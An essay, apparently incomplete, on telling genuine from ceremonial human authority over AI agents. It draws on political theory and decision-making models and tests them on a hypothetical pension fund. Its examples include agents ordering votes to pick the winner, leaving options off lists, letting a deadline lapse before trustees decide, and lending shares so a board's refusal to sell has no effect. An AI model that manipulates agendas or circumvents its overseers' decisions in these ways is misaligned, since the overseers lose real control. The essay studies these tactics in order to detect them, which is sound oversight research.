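# Genuine and Ceremonial Human Authority over AI Agents: Criteria and Tests

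## Formal, real and ceremonial authority

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps. Companies, public offices and private people give agents work that once needed a human decision at every step, such as trading, sorting claims, and writing and running software. Usually a person is still formally in charge, because they own the agent, approve its proposals or have the right to stop it. This formal authority does not determine how much the person affects what happens. The concepts for analysing that difference predate AI and come from constitutional history and the economics of the firm.

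Formal authority is the recognised right to decide a matter. Real authority is effective control over the decision. Authority is ceremonial when someone has the right to decide but little or no control over the decision.

### Authority, power and control

The political scientist Herbert Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, defined authority by behaviour. A subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets someone else's decision guide what he does, whatever he thinks of the decision's merits. Simon was writing about subordinates, but if rank is ignored, his definition awkwardly implies that a director who signs whatever her analyst recommends, without forming a view of her own, accepts the analyst's authority.

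Power is broader than authority because it does not require consent. According to EBSCO's summary, the sociologist Max Weber treated power as a social relationship that shapes how a society distributes its resources. Authority arises when people let someone else decide for them or submit voluntarily. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic risks, an AI system might have power without authority if its technical access exceeds its authorisation or if it influences the person who holds the right to decide. The analysis therefore recommends examining both what a system is authorised to do and what it can cause.

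Control is narrower than power. A lobbyist has power over a bill if her efforts change its chances of passing, but she controls it only if she can determine whether it passes. An agent's authority is the range of decisions it may make, and its autonomy is how independently it makes them. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) draws this distinction for supply chains. An agent has little authority but a lot of autonomy if, for example, it may pay only small invoices but pays them without supervision.

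### The dignified and the efficient

Walter Bagehot gave the classic account of ceremonial rule in *The Cabinet*, the opening essay of *The English Constitution* (1867). He divided old constitutions into "dignified" parts, which excite and preserve the reverence of the population, and "efficient" parts, which do the actual work of ruling. Queen Victoria headed the dignified parts and the Prime Minister headed the efficient ones.

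A second essay, *The Monarchy*, describes the Queen's formal position. She signed many papers that any clerk could have signed. Thousands of army commissions waited for her signature, and some men received their first commission years after leaving the service. She had no veto over legislation, and Bagehot wrote that she would have to sign her own death-warrant if both Houses of Parliament unanimously sent it up to her.

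Bagehot thought the dignified parts were useful because they bring a government the loyalty that it then uses: "They raise the army, though they do not win the battle." He even counted it a merit of royalty that it "acts as a disguise", behind which the real rulers can change without careless people noticing. Anyone who relies on the authority being real will see this as a problem, because the ceremonies go on unchanged while the decision-making moves elsewhere.

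An observer could not find the real ruler by reading the law. Under George III, the King really was the government. His minister, Lord North, disapproved of a war but carried it on because the King wanted it. The framers of the American constitution, who had suffered under that king, took the monarch for the true executive. By Victoria's time the monarchy had lost most of this control, although according to the law books it still had "a hundred such powers which waver between reality and desuetude".

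Bagehot's own test was to imagine how the government would get on without the Queen. This is close to counterfactual dependence, the idea that the outcome would have been different if the humans had chosen differently, but Bagehot's test removes the person instead of changing her choice. He believed that the government of the day would collapse without the Queen, even though her choice to sign or not to sign a bill made hardly any difference.

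The comparison with AI agents is limited because an elected Parliament chose Bagehot's Cabinet and could dismiss it. Voters therefore kept some control over the people who governed, even though the Queen's role was ceremonial. If a company's directors become its dignified part and its AI agents the efficient part, there may be no similar body that chooses the agents and can dismiss them.

### How a subordinate comes to decide

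Bagehot attributed the separation of formal and real authority to history and reverence. The economists Aghion and Tirole showed in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) that a difference in information alone can separate the two. They started from Simon's later definition, from 1951, in which a boss has authority over a worker if the worker lets the boss choose the worker's actions from within some "area of acceptance". They then asked what happens when the worker knows more than the boss.

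Their model has an agent and a principal, the person or body the agent acts for. The two face at least three projects, which look identical at the start. Each project would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as easier work or a better career. Doing nothing brings both zero. At least one project is so bad that neither would want to pick one at random.

Both sides now investigate. The principal learns the payoffs of every project with probability E, and the agent does with probability e. Each otherwise learns nothing. More effort raises these probabilities, at a rising cost. The agent then makes a proposal, and the principal, who has the formal authority, decides.

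In this model, an informed principal picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposed. If her investigation fails, picking a project blind would lose her money on average, and refusing everything would bring her zero. Approving the agent's proposal brings her something positive on average, because the agent's favourite project is usually worth something to her too. Rubber-stamping is therefore her best move, however conscientious she is. An agent that has learned nothing says so and recommends doing nothing.

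Suppose that E = 0.1 and e = 0.9:

| Who knows the payoffs | What happens | Probability | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The principal chooses | E × e | 9% |
| Only the principal | The principal chooses | E × (1 − e) | 1% |
| Only the agent | The principal approves the agent's choice | (1 − E) × e | 81% |
| Neither | Nothing | (1 − E) × (1 − e) | 9% |

The principal decides in 10% of cases. The agent has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, or 81%, and the principal approves all of the agent's decisions in those cases.

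How much this costs the principal depends on the congruence parameter, α. If B is the profit from the principal's favourite project, αB is what she can expect when the agent gets its own favourite instead. An α of 1 means that the agent's choice serves her as well as her own would. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, her expected profit is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

With α = 0.8 this comes to about 0.75B, and with α = 0.3 to about 0.34B. The agent decides 81% of the time in both cases, so congruence determines how much losing control harms the principal, but not how much control the principal has lost. Good results are therefore weak evidence of human authority, since a principal with a well-meaning agent can do well while deciding almost nothing.

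Congruence also affects how hard the principal tries to become informed. Her gain from being informed is (1 − αe)B, the difference between what she gets by choosing for herself and what the agent would have delivered anyway. With α = 0.8, that gain is 0.6B when the agent is informed half the time, but only 0.28B when the agent is informed nine times in ten. The principal therefore has less reason to check an agent that is more congruent or better informed, and she can lose control without anyone being careless.

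Overload has the same effect, because a principal with many subordinates must divide her attention among them, so E falls for each one. If the burden of attention rises with the square of the total, doubling the number of agents more than halves E. She has half as much attention for each agent, and each agent works harder because it is less likely to be overruled, which gives her less reason to look. Simon had already remarked that an officer's control weakens when he supervises too many people, and complained that the experts who recommended three, five or eleven subordinates never explained their numbers. The question is open again for AI, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or error.

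Urgency matters in this version of the model because the principal starts to investigate only after the agent has made a proposal, and each hour of delay loses an hour of profit. Suppose that α = 0.8, that discounting is negligible, and that she initially has roughly a one-in-ten chance per hour of finding the answer. Aghion and Tirole's condition then implies that she should approve the proposal immediately, without investigating, whenever the opportunity will last less than about forty hours. This assumes that a bad choice earns less on average but does not cause a disaster.

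Aghion and Tirole point out that the principal's formal authority becomes wholly ineffective only because, when uninformed, she would still rather approve a proposal than do nothing. If some proposals could do her real harm, and the agent can supply facts that she can verify, she may withhold approval until the agent has ruled out the harmful ones. She still cannot tell which of the remaining projects is best, but withholding approval has protected her from the harmful ones. A principal who can refuse without serious loss, and who can check the agent's answers, therefore has more authority than the formula alone suggests.

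The model's account of motivation may fit AI agents less well than its account of information. Human subordinates put in less effort when they expect the boss to overrule them, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that the extra initiative can make some loss of control worthwhile. They also find that a firm does best to keep its managers somewhat overloaded, because a busy manager cannot interfere. That reason for limiting oversight would not apply to a software agent that works equally hard whether or not anyone overrules it. It is also unsettled whether AI agents have anything like private benefits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* holds that most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though faults in their alignment can still produce results that nobody wanted. The 81% does not depend on a hidden agenda, since an honest agent that knows more than its principal also ends up deciding. *Behavioural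 feasible set* (2026), which applies the same theory to AI decision support, warns that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs while managers keep the final signature.

### In the loop and on the loop

Definitions of AI agents vary, but most combine goals, actions and some independence. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* describes systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them with some independence, using tools when a goal requires it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, includes only systems that can do most tasks on their own but rely on the principal for critical decisions. Formal authority usually covers these decisions.

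A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself and a person can step in. Much of the current usage of these terms comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished among robots that use force only on a human command, robots that a human operator supervises and can override, and robots that act with no human input.

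Aghion and Tirole's model fits the first arrangement unchanged. Their variant, "contingent delegation", fits the second. The agent starts a project without permission, and the principal can reverse it afterwards at a cost. She does so only when the gain exceeds that cost, and otherwise lets the project stand even when she knows that she would have chosen differently. If stopping an AI agent is costly, the agent therefore keeps control of every decision where the gain from stopping it would be smaller than the cost.

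*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* offers a finer scale of five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The essay lists meaningless rubber-stamping among the open problems for approvers.

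In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an American military lawyer, criticizes the loop phrases on two grounds. First, a person's place depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a safe speed and distance. Second, the phrases set no threshold for how much the human has to contribute, so a person who approves every proposal unread is fully in the loop.

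*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a tool that Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, and frequently followed the tool. EDPS treats this as people deferring to a machine while holding the ultimate authority. That may well be right, but frequent agreement cannot establish it, because an officer who studied the case and reached the same view as the tool would leave the same record as one who never looked.

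### Five trustees and a thousand decisions

In a hypothetical pension fund, five trustees each work ten hours a week. A team of AI agents prepares 1,000 decisions a week for them: which holdings to sell, how to vote the fund's shares, which outside managers to keep, and which requests for early payment to grant. Formally, the trustees have complete authority over the agents. No decision takes effect until the trustees approve it, and they may refuse any proposal and halt or dismiss the agents.

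The trustees have fifty hours a week between them, which is three minutes for each of the 1,000 decisions if no two trustees read the same file. Suppose a trustee needs half an hour to understand a decision well enough to make it herself. The trustees can then make 100 of the decisions, so E is 0.1. If the agents know enough to decide nine times in ten, they make 810 of the remaining 900. In the other 90, neither side knows enough, and nothing changes.

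The board could adopt a stricter rule under which all five trustees must study a decision before it counts as theirs. Ten hours a week would then cover only 20 decisions, and the agents' share would rise to 882. Dividing the files, however, may weaken each trustee's incentive to investigate. Aghion and Tirole find that equal partners who share profits may each investigate less, because each receives only a fraction of the gain from her own work and can hope that someone else has done it. Trustees do not receive the fund's profits, but they may also be tempted to leave the work to one another.

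Counting decisions is also a limited measure of control because the model treats all decisions as alike, which a real board would not do. Trustees who spent their fifty hours on the 100 largest matters might control most of the money while the agents settled 810 small ones, and few people would call those trustees ceremonial. But the trustees would need to know which matters were largest, and if the agents write the list of matters, the trustees depend on them for that too.

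The agents might not always want to help. In the model, a subordinate with useful early information shares it only if it would gain more from an informed principal than from getting its own way. The agent's congruence, which is the share of its best outcome it can expect when the principal chooses, must therefore exceed e. An agent that is informed 90% of the time would share only if it expected to get more than 90% of its best outcome. This applies only to agents with preferences of their own, which the fund's agents may or may not have.

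### What a criterion has to do

People have proposed many criteria for telling whether the trustees' authority is real or ceremonial. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists several things reviewers need: adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Other criteria include whether outcomes depend on what the trustees choose, whether their preferences are their own, whether they set the ends or only the means, and whether they could replace the agents without unacceptable losses. There are also legal standards. Three questions apply to every criterion: does it track real authority, can anyone measure it, and can anyone fake it?

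Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. One method they suggest is to find out who gets courted in an organisation. For the pension fund, that means watching whom outside investment firms try to sell to.

Whom the firms court is probably a fairly good indicator of real authority, because they lose business if they court the wrong party. It covers only the decisions that outsiders care about, which would not include a pensioner's request for early payment. The fund can measure it imperfectly by counting meetings and calls with the trustees, but it may never learn that a firm has rewritten its brochures to suit the way the agents read them.

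A firm that wanted the fund's business, and knew that the agents chose the managers, could easily pretend to seek the trustees' approval by taking all five to dinner while sending its real pitch to the agents.

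## Deciding, setting the agenda and shaping wants: three forms of power

Watching whom outsiders try to win over measures a reputation for power, and in the 1950s American social scientists disagreed about whether reputation is good evidence of power. The sociologist Floyd Hunter asked leaders in a large Southern city which ten people, from a list of forty, they would choose to decide on a community project. He concluded that a small group ran the city. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that Hunter's question did not distinguish between issues such as taxes, schools and new industry, so nobody could tell whether the same people led on all of them.

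The debate that followed produced three accounts of power, often called its "faces": winning open conflicts, keeping matters off the agenda, and shaping what other people want. Each requires different evidence. The pension fund's trustees could have one of these forms of power while its AI agents have the others.

### Winning open conflicts

Suppose a man on a street corner "commands" drivers to keep to the right, and they do. He has no power over them, Dahl argued, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who makes the traffic turn left does have power over the drivers. In general, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Dahl expressed this as a difference between two probabilities:

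M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts to bring it about, and p₂ is the probability if A does not. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a presidential appeal on television, and 0.1 without one, the President's M is 0.3.

Suppose the fund's trustees approve 95% of proposed sales when the agents recommend them, but only 10% of similar sales when the papers give the same facts without a recommendation. The agents' power over the board, M, is then 0.85. To estimate this, the fund would have to withhold some recommendations, and the result would hold only for that kind of decision. Dahl saw no valid way to add up power over different matters on one scale.

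Dahl's later study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), used a simpler method, which Lukes describes in *Power* (2005). For each major decision on urban renewal, public education and party nominations, Dahl recorded who had initiated the winning proposal, who had vetoed other people's proposals, and whose proposals had failed. Different people prevailed in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite governed the city. The fund could keep the same tally for matters on which trustees and agents initially want different things. The trustees have this form of power if they usually get their way, but the agents have it if they resubmit rejected proposals until the board gives in.

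The tally is useless when nobody disagrees, and it can mislead even when somebody does. Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 senators by influence, using recorded votes. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote and joined it would have ranked at the top, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A trustee who approves everything has the same kind of record, because she is always on the winning side. Dahl also imagined a company president whose officials immediately obey every new policy, although the head of sales proposed each one to him first. A useful record therefore has to show who took a position first, as well as who won.

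### Keeping matters off the agenda

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that Dahl looked only at open conflicts. People also have power if they can confine decisions to matters that do not threaten them. In New Haven, a citizens' commission had never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it was nearly powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike.

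Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution, which Lukes discusses, is better evidence for this argument. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air, but East Chicago acted in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. According to one campaigner, US Steel's executives would nod, agree that pollution was terrible and do nothing. For years the company's reputation was enough to keep the issue from coming up. Crenson also compared interviews from 51 cities and found that the pollution issue tended not to gain ground where industry had a reputation for power. A tally of open conflicts in Gary would have missed the company's influence, because for years there was no conflict to record.

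AI agents that prepare a board's papers can sometimes influence the outcome just by choosing the order of the votes, without a reputation like US Steel's. Suppose the five trustees must pick one of three outside managers, A, B or C. Two trustees rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and one ranks C over A over B. A majority of three to two prefers A to B, four to one prefer B to C, and three to two prefer C to A, so every manager would lose to one of the others.

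The board votes on two managers first, and the winner then faces the third:

| First vote | Second vote | Winner | Winner if trustees look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 3–2 | C beats A, 3–2 | C | B |
| B beats C, 4–1 | A beats B, 3–2 | A | C |
| C beats A, 3–2 | B beats C, 4–1 | B | A |

If the trustees vote each time for the manager they prefer, whichever manager enters last wins. An agent that knows their rankings can therefore choose the winner, even though the trustees vote freely and the count is honest.

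The last column shows what happens if the trustees know one another's rankings and plan ahead. In the first row, everyone can see that A would go on to lose to C, while B would beat C. The two trustees who like A best therefore vote for B, their second choice, and B wins. Planning ahead changes which order produces which winner, but each manager can still win under some order, so the agent keeps its control.

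Control over the order of votes has limits. If one manager would beat each of the others, that manager wins in any order. If five trustees ranked three options at random, their majorities would form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) only about 7% of the time, and the board can detect a circle by voting on all three pairs. Leaving an option out is a more general method because it needs no circle. Even a manager who would beat every rival can lose if the agents never mention her.

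### Testing who controls the agenda

The simplest agenda test is to count how many options came from humans. For a sample of decisions, the fund records every option the board considered and who first suggested it. If 100 decisions had three options each, and the trustees first suggested six of the 300, the human share is 2%.

A low share of human-originated options is only weak evidence against the trustees, since boards relied on staff for options long before AI. Trustees can also inflate the share by adding options that nobody would choose. Counting how many of the winning options a human originated is therefore more useful. Even this count is inaccurate if a trustee proposes something an agent suggested to her earlier, as with Dahl's company president.

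A second search tests the agenda more directly. The fund picks 20 past decisions at random and gives the original instructions, with the information available at the time, to a searcher who has not seen the agents' lists. The trustees then rank all the options without knowing who found which. If in six cases they prefer an option that the agents had left out, a fuller list would probably have changed those decisions. That is 30% of the sample, but with only 20 cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 50%.

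If the searcher is an AI system built on the same model as the agents, it may overlook the same options. A second search also covers only matters that reached the board. To find matters that never did, the fund could read pensioners' complaints that never appeared in a board paper, much as Bachrach and Baratz looked for grievances that had not become political issues.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate covert control from a general bias in the system. A second search does not separate them either. If a good manager is missing from the list, the agents may have hidden her or searched only a database that does not include her. The trustees lost the chance to choose her either way, but the remedies differ because a wider database would solve only the second problem.

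### Shaping what people want

Lukes, who first published his account in 1974, thought both sides in this debate were wrong to look for power only where there was a conflict or at least a grievance. A can also get its way by shaping what B wants, and B then has no grievance. On this view, the agents could win every vote honestly, with every option on the agenda, because the trustees had come to want what the agents proposed.

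To detect this, the fund would need to know what its trustees would have wanted without the agents. It could ask them to write down their aims before they see any of the agents' work, then compare how those aims change with how aims change among similar trustees at a fund that has no agents. If its trustees' aims move towards the agents' proposals and the other trustees' aims do not, that is some evidence of influence. It is weaker evidence of *improper* influence, because people also change their minds when they learn something.

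The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that nobody can study what did not happen. Infinitely many things fail to happen in any city, and an outsider who picks out the important ones may simply find what he expects. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people do not behave as a theory says they would if left alone, an observer may be unable to tell whether someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong.

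Lukes answers that something can be real even if it is hard to prove. He also points out that Dahl's definition already depends on what B would otherwise have done. In an open conflict, B's stated preference shows this. Where there is no conflict, the researcher has to find other evidence and identify how A's influence worked, as Crenson did by comparing Gary with East Chicago. Lukes also suggests watching what people do when the powerful relax their control, as happened in Czechoslovakia in 1968. The fund could run a similar test by switching the agents off for a month. A sudden change in the trustees' priorities would be informative, but the absence of one would prove little, since a lasting influence would continue beyond the month.

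Polsby's objection is therefore too strong, although it shows why this form of power is the hardest to measure. Lukes accepts that the evidence will never be conclusive. Gary was also an unusually easy case, because hardly anyone wants to breathe poison, at least if clean air does not mean losing their job. It is less obvious what a trustee should think about the risk of holding shares.

In 1974 Lukes said that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests, and he allowed that people can be mistaken about their interests. Critics objected that an observer could then overrule anyone by claiming to know their "real interests" better. Lukes saw the danger of a "paternalist licence for tyranny" and replied that B must identify B's real interests, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and independently of A's power. This reply is reasonable in principle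 but hard to apply to trustees who have worked with the agents every day for years.

A test of the trustees' authority doesn't need most of this theory. It has to establish what the trustees would want if the agents had not influenced them, but not whether those wants would be good for them. Deciding which influences or decisions matter still requires value judgments. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, argue that every conception of power involves such judgments, including those that researchers present as purely analytic. The fund should therefore choose which decisions count as important before it looks at who won them.

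In 2005 Lukes withdrew part of his definition and accepted that A can have power over B while serving B's interests. An agent that changed the trustees' aims for the better would therefore still have had power over them. Lukes also accepted that power is a capacity, which someone may have without ever using it, as the philosopher Peter Morriss had argued. The tests so far mainly detect the use of power, but agents that have never manipulated the order of votes may still be able to do so. To assess that capacity, the fund should check who has permission to write, reorder and close the board's list of options.

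### Acting before anyone decides

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI adds a fourth form of power. They call it anticipatory influence when AI systems forecast events and rank what people see, and "pre-emptive power" when the systems can also act on their forecasts, alone or with people, before the events occur. By the time anyone visibly decides, some outcomes are no longer possible. Their follow-up, *AI Power at Tempo* (2026), emphasises what happens by default before any formal decision.

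Much of this is agenda-setting done early. Tumin and Edelmann's examples include how dashboards and queues are ordered, which affects what people consider. Bachrach and Baratz's account already covered such ordering, even when it is unconscious. The list of four was not new either, since Haugaard (2019) had already discussed one in the Russian edition of *Rethinking the Four Dimensions of Power*.

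Leaving an option off a list is still different from making it unavailable. Suppose the agents predict in March that the trustees will want a new manager in June. They open talks with managers A and B, which needs no approval, and let C's deadline for new clients pass. In June the list contains only A and B. A second search using June's information finds nothing missing, because C is no longer available. The fund would discover the problem only if it had a dated record of which managers were available in March.

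Pre-emption therefore deserves its own test, but it is not a wholly new kind of power, since a human clerk could also let a deadline pass. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, from 1964, describes an older definition of power as the ability to restrict outcomes, which already covers this case. The agents add scale, because a team of them that prepares 1,000 decisions a week handles far more deadlines than a clerk does.

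However, not everything the agents can do is a loss for the trustees. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates power *over* people from power *to* do things. A medical researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and so able to do more, but her patients become able to do more too. Even power over others need not disempower them. A good basketball coach directs the players with their consent and for their benefit. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over someone, which always disempowers that person.

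Bales adds that gaining or using the power to do things can still disempower others, for example by using up resources they need. The agents did something similar when they let C's deadline pass.

In the original fund example, the trustees made 100 decisions a week and the agents made another 810. If the trustees choose their own 100 and could not have dealt with the rest, the agents have made the fund more capable without taking those 100 decisions away from the trustees. If the agents choose which 100 files the trustees see, they also have power over the trustees, even if they never influence how a trustee votes.

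## Whether outcomes depend on what the humans choose

A trustee can read a file carefully, vote freely and win the vote, and still not get what she wanted. Suppose the board refuses to sell its shares in a mining company because it wants to vote at the company's annual meeting. The agents keep the shares but lend them to another investor, who holds the voting rights until the loan ends. The fund therefore cannot vote at the meeting, just as if it had sold the shares.

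The fund's ownership of the shares depended on the trustees' choice, since a decision to sell would have ended it, but the fund's vote at the meeting did not. Anyone who claims that outcomes depend on the trustees therefore has to say which outcomes.

A first measure, from Dahl, is the probability of an outcome when the humans approve it minus its probability when they refuse. If the fund sells in 98% of cases when the board approves a sale and in 5% when the board refuses, the vote makes a difference of 93 percentage points. The board then has real power, even if it never uses it. But the measure doesn't show whether the board simply approves whatever the agents recommend, in which case sales still depend on the vote but the agents' recommendation determines how the board votes.

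### Tracking and tracing

The debate over autonomous weapons led to a demand for "meaningful human control", partly because a person can be in the loop and only press a button when a light comes on. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so a good result alone is not enough. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its pictures but would have labelled a husky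 in snow a wolf. Similarly, if trustees want to leave the coal industry and the agents sell a coal company only because the price has fallen, the agents are not tracking the trustees' reason, even though the trustees may be pleased with the sale.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes the condition as the extent to which a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and intentions. But the controllers can be any relevant people, including designers and legislators. Agents could therefore be under human control if they served the company that built them and ignored the trustees. A test of the trustees' authority has to measure how far the agents' behaviour varies with the trustees' own reasons.

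Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who can understand its capabilities and realises that others may hold her responsible for its effects. If the engineers know the agents' limits but assume that the board will deal with those limits, and the board accepts responsibility but overestimates the agents, no one person meets both requirements.

Tracing is more useful for assigning responsibility than for detecting present control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, yet his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Similarly, trustees who knowingly appointed agents they could never overrule would be responsible for what followed, although their later votes changed nothing.

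### Outcomes with more than one sufficient cause

Simple counterfactual tests have trouble with overdetermined outcomes, which have two or more causes that would each have been enough. If all five trustees vote for a sale, no single trustee's vote makes a difference, because the sale would have passed without it. But it would be odd to conclude that none of them contributed to the sale.

One solution is to ask how far each trustee was from making a difference. A person's action is pivotal if changing it alone would change the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe an earlier model in which a person's responsibility is

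1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make her action pivotal. In a vote of three to two, each member of the majority is already pivotal, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1. In a vote of four to one, one other supporter would have to switch sides first, which gives 1/2. In a unanimous vote of five, two would have to switch, which gives 1/3.

The same formula works for a machine. Suppose the trustees order a sale on the day that an automatic rule would have sold the shares anyway. Switching off the rule would make their order pivotal, so N is 1 and their responsibility is 1/2.

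However, the formula counts the changes without accounting for how likely they are. Suppose four trustees always follow the agents' recommendation and the fifth decides independently. When all five vote for a sale, she scores 1/3, although her vote could matter only if two of the others voted against the recommendation, which they never do. A separate objection, from Douer and Meyer, is that the formula applies to one known set of past actions, while a system designer needs to know what the human will contribute on average over many uncertain cases.

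*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) addresses overdetermined failures by calling a bad outcome "inevitable" if a human-only system would also have produced it, and "avoidable" otherwise. The human is responsible for an inevitable outcome if the AI referred the case to them. If it did not, the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism are responsible. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the AI and the designer may seem odd, since a referral would have changed nothing, but they defend the rule as a standard for how AI should behave. The rule may be a sensible way to assign blame, but it does not measure human control over the outcome.

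For the pension fund, it is more useful to treat the board as one decision-maker and check what happened after each refusal. If the board refused 50 proposals last year, and the agents reached much the same result by another route in ten of those cases, at least a fifth of its refusals had little effect. The share loan would be one of the ten. This is fairly easy to measure, provided someone other than the agents decides what counts as much the same result.

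### The human share

Douer and Meyer proposed a measure of their own that covers many decisions at once. It uses entropy, which is a measure of how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A decision that is certain to be "yes" has an entropy of zero, and one that is "yes" 97% of the time has an entropy of only 0.19 bits, because a guess of "yes" will nearly always be right. In general, if an outcome Z can take several values z with probabilities p(z), its entropy is

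H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Now let Y be the machine's output. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who already knows Y. The human share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

The measure is 0 if the machine's output determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing the output does not help predict the outcome. In the full version, Y includes everything the machine has measured and inferred, as well as its output.

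Suppose the fund's agents recommend "yes" half the time, and the trustees say "yes" to 90% of the proposals the agents favour and 20% of those they oppose. Overall the board says "yes" 55% of the time, so H(Z) is 0.99 bits. Once the recommendation is known, 0.60 bits of uncertainty remain, so the human share is about 60%. The board and the agents disagree in only 15% of cases, so the human share is not the same as the rate of disagreement.

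Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. A human operator sees the classification, has her own separate observation, and makes the final decision. The crucial quantity is the "sensitivity" of the operator and of the machine, which is how well each can tell targets from non-targets. Sensitivity is the distance between the average reading for a target and the average reading for a non-target, in standard deviations. The model assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of both its classification and her own observation.

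| Machine's sensitivity compared with the human's | Human share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Nearly 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

These figures hold when the machine weights each kind of error as the operator does. If the weights differ, the operator has a reason to rely less on the machine, even when it is superior. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the share is below 10% when their evidence thresholds for attacking are similar and 40–50% when the thresholds differ more than tenfold.

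The model's operator is perfectly rational, so the low shares do not come from laziness. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a better-informed subordinate ends up deciding because following it is sensible. The share is the same whether the operator is in the loop or on it, because she has the final say in both cases and the model ignores the time she needs to exercise it.

### Students, rectangles and a dairy

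*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality-control workers who decided from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. Defective items, 40% of the total, were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed whether a machine had classified the item as defective. Students gained one point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

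Half the students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, which gave them a sensitivity of 1. The others had an easier task and a sensitivity of 2.3. Everyone did 100 trials with a weak machine (sensitivity 1) and 100 with an accurate one (sensitivity 2.3). The first 50 trials with each machine were mainly for practice.

In a second experiment, 30 new students did the hard version with two accurate machines. One machine weighed errors the same way the students' scoring did. The other had a much lower threshold for calling an item defective, so it caught 99.6% of the defective items but also flagged 65% of the good ones.

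| Students | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Accurate, same weighting | 12% | 43% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Accurate, different weighting | 73% | 85% |

The model predicted the order broadly correctly, but it badly underestimated how much weak students would rely on themselves when the machine was better and shared their priorities. Those students overrated their own ability. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the accurate machine was 2.0, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. Judging rectangles is very different from running a pension fund, but the result suggests that a high human share is not a reliable sign of good oversight.

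The students' ratings of their own contribution matched the measured shares quite well, but outsiders may be worse judges. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli dairy where an alarm tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and needs cleaning. The alarm is right 99.975% of the time. Flushing a full tank with detergent costs about 5,040 shekels, and checking an empty one by hand costs about 750 in lost production. Even when the operator suspects a false alarm, the expected cost is about 11 shekels if he obeys it and about 748 if he checks. He should therefore always obey the alarm, so his share is zero.

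Douer and colleagues then described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator they asked thought the man had acted mostly correctly, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer all held him fully responsible. They asked only one person in each job, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the worry that people attribute control to whoever pressed the button.

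### Three reviewers

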